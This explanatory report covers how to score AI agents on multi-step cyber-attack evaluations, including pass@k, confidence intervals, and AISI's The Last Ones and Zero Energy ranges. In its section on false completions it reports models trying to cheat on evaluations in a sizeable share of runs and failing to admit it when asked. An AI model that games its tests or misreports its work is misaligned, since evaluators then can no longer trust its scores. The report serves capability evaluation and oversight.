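Harder tasks produce more mistakes of every kind, so these figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next. Sinha and colleagues tested that directly by having models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. They rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. The effect disappeared in models that reasoned at length before answering, so it may matter less for today's leading agents.

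An agent that repairs a mistake before completing a step normally still gets credit for the step, so this kind of recovery just raises p. The equal-step formula is inaccurate when mistakes carry over into later steps, or when some runs start off on a better path than others. For example, if half the runs pass each step with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.90, runs complete an average of 18 of the 32 steps and 38% finish the task. If every run had the same probability of passing each step, an average of 18 would imply that 29% finish.

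### The figures to publish beside the average

The most useful figure to report alongside the average is the share of runs that completed each step. From it, a reader can work out the pass rates and the distribution of stopping points, and so tell whether an average of 22 steps comes from runs that all hit the same obstacle or from a mix of early failures and full completions. Evaluators should also record why each run stopped, because a run that used up its budget, like most of the unsuccessful runs that Li and colleagues observed, may not have failed at the next step.

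Ten runs provide very few attempts at the late steps, so the pass rates for those steps are uncertain. If only three runs reach a step and all three pass it, the true pass rate could still plausibly be as low as 37%. Evaluators can get more evidence by starting extra runs partway through the task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 when testing whether a model could spread and sustain itself. They ran the model ten times from a prepared starting point at each milestone and combined the results.

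On one task with four milestones, two models failed all ten attempts at every milestone, and the researchers put the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700. Ten failed attempts at the whole task would have given a limit of about 28% by the same method. The tighter limit depends on assuming that the milestones are independent and the prepared starting points are typical. Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates of this kind can be too low. For example, a model that reaches a milestone by itself may have learned something useful on the way.

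*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes comparing the completion rate of full runs with a rate predicted from the individual stages. The evaluator makes the prediction by multiplying the pass rates from the prepared starting points, so rates of 90% and 80% on two stages predict a completion rate of 72%. If full runs finish less often than predicted, mistakes may be carrying over from one stage to the next. If they finish more often, the prepared starts may have made the task harder than it is, and a very low estimate based on those starts would be poor evidence for ruling out the capability.

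## What does a full completion in one of several runs show?

One genuine completion proves that a model can finish the task, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would. That rate matters because a low one may be enough for an attacker with a hundred tries, though not for an attacker with only one. To judge risk from a handful of runs, an evaluator has to estimate the rate, allow for the uncertainty in that estimate and decide how many tries a real attacker would get.

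### At least one success, or success every time

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to do k runs of each task and count the tasks with at least one success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that the result can be very noisy. They do a larger number of runs, n, count the successes, c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs would contain a success:

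pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed. The invented record had three successes in ten runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced the opposite measure, the chance that all k runs succeed:

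C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Three successes in ten runs give very different results on the two measures.

| Number of tries, k | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 7% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 0% |

The gap can be large in real tests too. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one category. It succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%. Yao and colleagues care about the lower figure because customers need an agent that works every time. The higher figure matters to an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker needs success every time only when a single failure would ruin the plan, for instance if a model has to avoid notice on five occasions.

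A simpler formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 83% for five tries instead of 92%. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because an unlucky sample lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it.

The standard formula is right on average, but with few runs it can be far off. One success in ten would have put pass@5 at 50%, and two would have put it at 78%. With three successes, the formula gives 100% for eight or more tries, because any eight of these ten runs include a success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula needs independent runs and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues did 200 runs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

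Evaluators also have to apply the formula to each task separately before averaging. A completion rate of 30% over 100 tasks could mean the model has a 30% chance on every task, or that it always finishes 30 tasks and never finishes the other 70. Five tries per task would raise the score to about 83% in the first case and leave it at 30% in the second. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs usually all pass or all fail suggests many real test suites are closer to the second case.

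### How much can ten runs establish?

An exact 95% interval gives the range of true completion rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a result at least as high as the one observed, or the chance of one at least as low, would be less than 2.5%.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
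| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 72 | 0% | 0% to 5% |

Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot complete a task. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time, and an evaluator would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 5%. That need not be expensive for a single task. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, a run with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, 72 runs would cost around $720 for one task and about $50,000 for a suite of 70. AISI acknowledged that its own samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

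Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the nine successes were assigned at random among the 20 runs, the two versions' totals would differ by at least three 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these completions alone are not enough to show it.

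The choice of when to stop can also distort the result. Suppose an evaluator repeats a task until the model first succeeds, then divides one success by the number of runs. If the model's true success rate is 30%, this estimate would average about 52%, because the evaluator always stops on a success. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes a more careful rule that adds runs while the estimate is uncertain and stops once it is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned runs each, the rule removed 57% to 97% of the runs. It is more cautious with weak models, where rare successes matter most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that works this way.

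Some evaluators require more than one success. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky one-offs. A model with a 30% chance of success per run would meet that rule 47% of the time, compared with 83% if one success were enough. The stricter rule is reasonable for tracking progress across many tasks. It is harder to justify for deciding whether a model can complete an attack at all, because no one completes a long attack by a lucky guess, and an attack that succeeds one time in ten could still do serious harm.

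### The case for counting the best run

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that evaluators should take retries seriously. An attacker usually knows when an attack has worked, since it yields access or data that the attacker didn't have before. There is often a lot of money at stake, which makes it worth paying for more attempts. And some targets can't react: a person looking for weaknesses in a program can work on a private copy and start again after every failure. If each try has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent tries have a

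1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

chance of producing at least one.

Published tests have allowed very different numbers of tries. Wei and colleagues list 3 for Cybench (a public set of CTFs), 10 for the joint British and American tests of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of solving each puzzle on each try would score an average of 14%, 40%, 46% and 79% respectively.

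Counting successes can also understate what an agent can achieve with retries. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on AI agents that look for security flaws, recommends combining the findings of repeated runs, because different runs may take different paths and uncover different flaws. An agent that looks mediocre in any one run could find most of the flaws over ten runs.

The value of one success among several attempts depends on being able to recognise it. Chen and colleagues had a version of their coding model, Codex, write 100 answers to each problem. When they used software tests to pick out a correct answer, the model solved 77.5% of the problems. When they picked the answer with the highest model confidence, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% it solved with a single answer. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many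 academic fields. Repeated answers within a run raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. Stealing a file or capturing a flag provides that feedback automatically, but a biological protocol has to be tested in a laboratory, which takes time and materials.

### When failure can end the attempt

Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that can be reset from targets where earlier attempts affect later ones, and they set k to 1 for the second kind. For example, a login system may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and defenders may block an intruder they have noticed.

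Between unlimited free retries and a single try, there is a simple middle case. Let s be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try ends the whole campaign, for example because the defenders notice. The attacker succeeds at once with probability s. Otherwise, with probability (1 − s)(1 − d), the attempt fails but the campaign survives, and the attacker is back at the start. The overall chance of success, P, therefore satisfies

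P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P,

which gives

P = s / (s + d − sd).

If s is 5% and d is 50%, P is 0.05/0.525, or 9.5%, even with no limit on the number of tries.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | 5% success per try | 30% success per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 46% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% |

If a fraction d of failures end the campaign, retries can multiply the chance of success by at most 1/d. Unlimited retries can't double that chance if half of all failures end the campaign, but they remain very valuable if only one failure in a hundred does.

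People who favour best-of-n tend to imagine an attacker who works on copies, or one who would be happy with any of a large number of victims. The second kind of attacker can try 20 companies once each and have a 64% chance of getting into at least one, even if every failure alerts the company concerned. People who favour the completion rate tend to imagine an attacker who has one well-defended target and must avoid being noticed. Both pictures are realistic for some attacks, but warnings shared between companies would make the 20 tries less independent, and an attacker with a single target can practise first. Wei and colleagues describe how attackers could study a target, build an imitation of it and improve their AI agent there before attacking once. Their chance of success might then be well above 5%.

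A test with no defenders measures s but not d. Until evaluators measure how often failed runs would have raised an alarm and what would have happened next, a best-of-n result is strong evidence about attacks on copies or on many weak targets, but closer to an upper limit on success against one alert organisation.

### More runs or longer runs?

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long run or divide them among several short ones. AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Fifty million tokens is also enough for 25 of the short runs. If the 5% is the model's chance on one particular task and the runs are independent, 25 short runs have a 72% chance of at least one success, so splitting the tokens is clearly better. But if the 5% is an average over a suite in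 which the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, repeating the short runs will never raise the share of tasks solved above 5%.

Some tasks can't be completed in a short run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one, so a small budget rules out the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the 80% time horizon of leading models on its CTFs rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks in the joint work with Irregular were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

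McFadyen and colleagues used existing runs by six models to compare one run with the full budget against ten runs with a tenth of the budget each. They counted a task as solved if the model solved it in any run.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
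| TerminalBench (technical tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Ten short runs beat one long run on every benchmark, but by much less on the three where the model uses tools and builds on its earlier work. On those three, the short runs did better only at budgets near the top of the range. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did better with one long run. The comparison didn't include cyber tasks, but those also involve building on earlier work, so long runs probably matter more for them than the averages for medical and academic questions suggest.

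The best way to divide a token budget may lie between one long run and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after an agent has filled its working memory a few times, further tokens in the same run help no more than tokens spent on new runs. With 100 million tokens for a packing puzzle, three runs did better than either one long run or ten short ones. They beat the single run by 264 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons.

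Agents can also work in teams. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents into ten teams, let the members of each team work together and kept the best team's result. On 10 of 12 long tasks, which included developing software exploits, the best team outperformed the best of the agents working alone. Best-of-n from solo runs may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with the same number of agents.

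Irregular suggests choosing the length of a run by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per run and a 5% success rate, for example, a success costs $200 on average, which wouldn't deter many criminals. The cost per success is high for very short runs because almost none succeed. It falls as the token budget per run grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who can retry cheaply would choose the run length with the lowest cost per success. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that, for programming problems, the best plan with a large enough total budget is to repeat the most cost-efficient method until it works.

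An evaluator who wants to find the limit of a model's ability may need a token budget well above the most economical one, but more tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), much larger budgets barely improved one model's success rate on Cybench, even though it had regularly used up its original budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting success rate against budget, which shows whether more tokens help.

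### When the completion isn't genuine

Automatic scoring can record a success that the model didn't earn. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works. Successes due to cheating made up at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a test that uses known software flaws.

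Best-of-n scoring magnifies the effect of even these small shares. If 4.8% of runs on a task end in a false success, they add at most 4.8 percentage points to its completion rate, but the chance that ten runs include at least one is 39%. In practice the problem is more concentrated, since CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks. "Solved at least once" could therefore be wrong for several models on the same task.

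Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that flagged the attempts may have missed some. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked. AISI's staff read the logs before publishing capability scores, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published result. Testers often lack the time to do this before a release.

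The completion rate depends on how evaluators score a false success once they find it. Suppose one of the three successes in the invented record was false. Counting it as a failure gives a completion rate of 2 in 10, or 20%. Dropping the run gives 2 in 9, or 22%, and leaving it as a success gives 30%. The conclusion that the model can do the whole task holds in each case, because two genuine completions remain. If the false success had been the only success recorded, that conclusion would have been wrong.

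Each of these rules can bias the result. Counting a run with cheating as a failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats early may have been able to do the task honestly. Dropping such runs can remove most of the evidence on hard tasks, if those are the tasks where models cheat. Counting cheating as success can credit a model with skills it never used, though a shortcut that would also work on a real target still deserves credit. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

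Evaluators sometimes can't tell from the log whether a solve was genuine. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined 1,056 flags that six models had recovered in CTFs. It separated flags that a model obtained after a visible attack on the target from flags that it looked up, produced only in its own reasoning, or got from the target with no attack on record. An evaluator could use these categories to report a range whose lower bound counts only the clearly genuine solves and whose upper bound also includes the unclear cases.

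When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon varied enormously, depending almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
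| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A few long tasks strongly influence estimates this high, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, by The Decoder's count. When METR dropped the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

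## What did each score say about the UK institute's cyber ranges?

AISI has tested successive models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, and has published the average number of steps completed, the best runs and the number of full completions. These results cover the months in which models went from stalling halfway through the attack to finishing it, so they show which changes each score captured or missed.

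### Two ranges with a planned route

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four connected sub-networks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder reports that a model starts without login credentials and has to reach a protected database. The 32 steps follow the chain of weaknesses AISI built in, so the step score measures how far a run got along that route. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack and later raised the estimate to 20.

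Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has only seven steps. Completing one adds 14 percentage points to the score, compared with 3 on The Last Ones, so the same percentage can represent very different amounts of work.

Neither range has active defenders, so AISI treats a completion as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks that an intruder has already entered. It does not claim to know how the model would do against a well-defended network.

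### The record for The Last Ones

The results for the first two models in the table below come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The rest come from AISI's later reports and from a joint assessment with its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | Date | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Best run | Runs that finished |
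|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | – | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | – | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | 22 at most | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100 million | – | 32 | 1 to 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 100 million | – | 32 | 6 of 10 |
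| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 100 million | 11 | – | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 100 million | 17 | 32 | 1 of 10 |

AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens and Mythos Preview up to ten times that, so the gap between GPT-4o's 1.7 steps and Mythos Preview's 22 reflects both a better model and a larger budget. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 in 18 months.

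AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each at the full budget, but gave four other models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, only five. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true completion rate as high as 52%, so these results are only weak evidence that those four models can't finish. Their step averages are still informative.

### February: half the steps and no completions

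Opus 4.6 was the strongest model on the range until April. It completed half the steps on average with the larger budget, and no run by any model had reached the end.

The best single run by any of the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. An expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, or 43% of the estimated 14 hours for all 32. The step count made the run look much closer to the end than it was, because the ten remaining steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step.

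Expert hours are a better guide to how much work was left, but they are rough estimates. AISI's later estimate for the whole attack is 20 hours, six more than the earlier one. The run covered 60% of the work if those six hours all belong to the steps it completed, and 30% if they all belong to the other steps. The remaining hours also didn't show how soon a model would finish the attack. Mythos Preview finished it about two months after the release of Opus 4.6.

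Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved the average number of steps completed by up to 59%. Opus 4.6, which went from 9.8 steps to about 16, must be close to that maximum. The operator needs no extra skill to get this improvement, and a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI only roughly $85.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps to the average, and AISI saw no plateau. If that pattern had continued, Opus 4.6 would have averaged about 22 steps with a billion tokens, the same as Mythos Preview with 100 million. AISI did not test budgets as large as a billion tokens, and a single very hard step could have broken the pattern. The completion rate of Opus 4.6 was zero at both budgets, so it showed no benefit from the extra tokens.

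### April and May: the first completions

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, which happened to equal the best single run in the earlier paper. That average combines two quite different groups of runs. Three of the ten runs finished all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18.

Mythos Preview's unsuccessful runs got only slightly further than an average run by Opus 4.6. If its three successful runs had stopped where the others typically did, it would have averaged 18 steps instead of 22, so those three runs account for most of its six-step lead. Most runs improved a little and three completed every step, but a reader who saw only the average might infer that every run had improved by a similar amount.

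Reports differ on how many runs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed. OpenAI's system card for the model (the safety report that accompanies a release) gave AISI's result as 1 in 10, The Decoder reported 2 in 10, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 in 10. New runs or a different version of the model may explain the change. If each report describes a separate set of ten runs, chance alone could explain it, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would complete one, two or three runs out of ten 77% of the time.

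In all three reports, GPT-5.5 finished the attack in at least one of ten attempts, so its best-of-ten completion score is the same. This is the steadier finding, but it also gives GPT-5.5 the same score as the newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times. According to the system card, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never finished.

The best result on Cooling Tower improved even faster, from three of seven steps to the whole attack in about three months. In AISI's paper, the most recent models were the first to complete any of the steps reliably. They averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't finish the range in April, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs in May.

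The low step average gave little indication of this. The range has only seven steps, so a model can make a lot of progress within one step and score nothing for it. AISI points out that the improvement came from a later version of the same model, not a new release, so a score published at launch can be out of date within weeks.

### July: a similar average with a different verdict

The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closest to a direct test of the two scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, one step further than Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. But one of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the range, and none of Opus 4.6's did.

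One completion against none is no real evidence that Kimi finishes more often. A model with a true completion rate of 10% would fail all ten runs 35% of the time, so the two models could easily be equally capable. Still, UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the single completion, as they couldn't have from the average, that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when given a way in and told to attack.

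The same assessment placed Kimi significantly below the frontier, because the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi can average fewer steps than its rivals and still be able to do something dangerous, as its completion shows. A government that wants to know who is ahead needs the average, but a company with a poorly protected network should care more about the completion.

The institutes have sometimes drawn different conclusions from the same count. According to OpenAI's account, AISI judged that finishing one run in ten "may indicate" that GPT-5.5 is able to attack such networks, whereas the same result for Kimi "indicates" this ability. The firmer wording is easier to defend, though readers can't tell from either phrase how often an attack would succeed.

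How often the model succeeds matters more for Kimi than for the American models, because Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Users could then retry as often as they liked without Moonshot seeing. The number of tries they would need is very uncertain, because Kimi succeeded only once in ten attempts.

Step averages are still the only way to compare models that never finish. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models would score zero on completions. But AISI warns that the curves don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to follow a long plan. Someone with security training could help with a missing skill, but a model that can't follow a long plan might stall again a few steps later.

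### Fewer completions than the averages imply

If every step of The Last Ones were equally hard, a model's average number of steps completed would predict how often it finishes the whole range. Every model with a published average above 15 steps finished less often than its average would predict.

| Model | Average steps | Completion rate if steps were equally hard | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
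| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

(The last row assumes that the average of 28.5 describes the same two models as the completion counts.) Chance could explain any one of these gaps, but all four are in the same direction. This fits the expert hours, most of which also fall near the end. Token budgets probably contribute too, because a run that reaches the late steps has already used much of its budget, and AISI found that models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

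The last row also shows that the range could measure little further improvement. If 13 of 20 runs finished and the average was 28.5 steps, the seven unfinished runs must have averaged 22, which matches the best run of any model in AISI's first paper. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models from one another.

### Zero Energy: a range without a planned route

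AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal. To succeed, a model has to find a route the designers didn't know about. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design.

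AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

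GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which was cut short by a fault in AISI's equipment. Leaving it out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would lower the completion rate to 92% and hardly change the conclusion.

Both Astra models have a completion rate of 100%, but the newer one typically took little more than a third of the time and cost 39% as much. Time and cost are therefore useful for comparing models that finish nearly every run, as step averages are for models that finish none.

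The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is also a best-of-n result. It comes from the fastest of twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The median is a better guide to what one attempt would cost an attacker, but the fastest run matters more for defenders because it shows how little time they might have.

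Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test, including a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models still had no login credentials, but they started in much the same position as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

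Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team to detect and respond to intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but less to search. The twelve successes therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could avoid detection or stay in a live network for long. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

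Even with these limits, the result is stronger evidence of dangerous capability than any completion of The Last Ones. A model can finish The Last Ones by recognising the kinds of weakness designers tend to plant. On Zero Energy, both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber attacks.

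### What is a step when nobody planned the route?

AISI designed Zero Energy to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves, and its headline results are completions, times and costs. A step average like the one for The Last Ones would be hard to define because Zero Energy has no planned chain of 32 steps that every successful attacker must complete. Two successful runs may have few actions in common.

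An evaluator could give points for each new level of access the model gains or each part of the network it controls, regardless of the steps it took to get there. The evaluator could set these scoring rules before testing, but they would reward detours. A model that took over ten unimportant machines might outscore one that was a single move from the goal.

Evaluators could instead write the list afterwards, from the logs of successful runs. The steps would be real, but the list would exist only after some model had solved the range, so evaluators could not have used it as an early warning. Scoring against it would also undervalue a failed run that was making progress on a route no successful run had used.

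A third approach measures progress without using steps. When a run fails, the evaluator saves the state of the network and the model's notes, then lets a model that can solve the range continue from there. If the stronger model finishes much faster than it does from the beginning, the failed run had made progress. The time saved could serve as a partial score that doesn't depend on the route taken. This would require more computing and a model that can solve the range, which both Astra models now can.

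GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious candidate for such a test. Its completion rate would be zero whether it made no progress or stopped just short of the goal every time. The difference matters for judging whether a skilled person could use Sol, or a model like it, to attack a hardened network.

### Reading one score at a time

Someone who followed only one score through 2026 would have reached these conclusions about the best models on the hardest AISI range they completed or nearly completed.

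| Score | February: The Last Ones | April: The Last Ones | December: Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | "Models get halfway" | "The best model gets two-thirds of the way" | No headline figure |
| Completion rate | "Models always fail" | "The best model fails seven times in ten" | "The best models always succeed" |
| Best-of-n completion | "No model has done it" | "One model can do it" | "Two models can do it without a planted route" |

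In February, only the average progress score would have given any warning. GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 both had a completion rate of zero, although Opus 4.6 got almost six times as far with the same budget. Someone tracking only completions would have seen no progress for 18 months and then a sudden success in April.

The average was the least useful score in April, because a rise from 16 steps to 22 looks like another ordinary improvement. The best-of-ten result showed at once that a model could carry out the whole attack. After that, the best-of-ten result could go no higher on The Last Ones, while the highest completion count rose from three in ten to seven in ten by July.

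By December, the completion rate was the most informative of the three scores, because it showed that success was routine. The rates of 30% in April and 100% in December come from different ranges, so the change between them isn't a reliable measure of progress. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder but can't say by how much, and the setup error made it easier than planned, also by an unknown amount. Ability probably increased more than the two percentages suggest, but how much more can't be worked out from them.

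## How do capture-the-flag and exploit benchmarks give credit?

AISI could count steps on The Last Ones because it had planned the attack route. A CTF usually has only a flag, so a failed run scores zero however close it came. Some benchmarks give partial credit for answering questions on the way to the flag. Others give credit according to how much control the model gains over its target.

### Cybench, with and without help

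*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level puzzles from four CTF competitions. It measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Many puzzles were too hard for the models of 2024, so *Cybench* also includes subtasks for each puzzle, a series of questions with fixed answers that ends with "What is the flag?"

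In unguided mode, the model gets only the puzzle and its files. In subtask mode, it gets the first question, a limited number of turns and one chance to answer, then moves on to the next question whether or not its answer was right. The two modes produce three scores.

| Score | Help | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided performance | None | The flag (0 or 1) |
| Subtask-guided performance | All the questions | The flag (0 or 1) |
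| Subtask performance | All the questions | Share of questions answered correctly |

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. Its subtask score was 0.8 and its subtask-guided score was 1. A model that answered only the first four correctly would also have a subtask score of 0.8, but its subtask-guided score would be 0 because it missed the flag.

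The same example shows how much the questions reveal. GPT-4o's only mistake was on the second question, which asked which file contained a certain flaw. The third question named the file. In unguided mode, a model that looked in the wrong file might never have recovered, but here GPT-4o lost one point and continued with the right answer. Even when a question names nothing, the model learns that there is something to find and roughly what it is. Guided success therefore shows that a model can carry out someone else's plan, while unguided success also requires it to work out the plan and abandon approaches that fail.

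Guided scores are useful as an approximation of how a model would do when working with a person who knows what to look for. They probably overestimate this, since the people who wrote the questions already had the solution, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar system wouldn't. The two modes also allot turns differently, so the extra information doesn't explain the whole gap between them. Help can also make results worse, as it did when Shao and colleagues gave a hint to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

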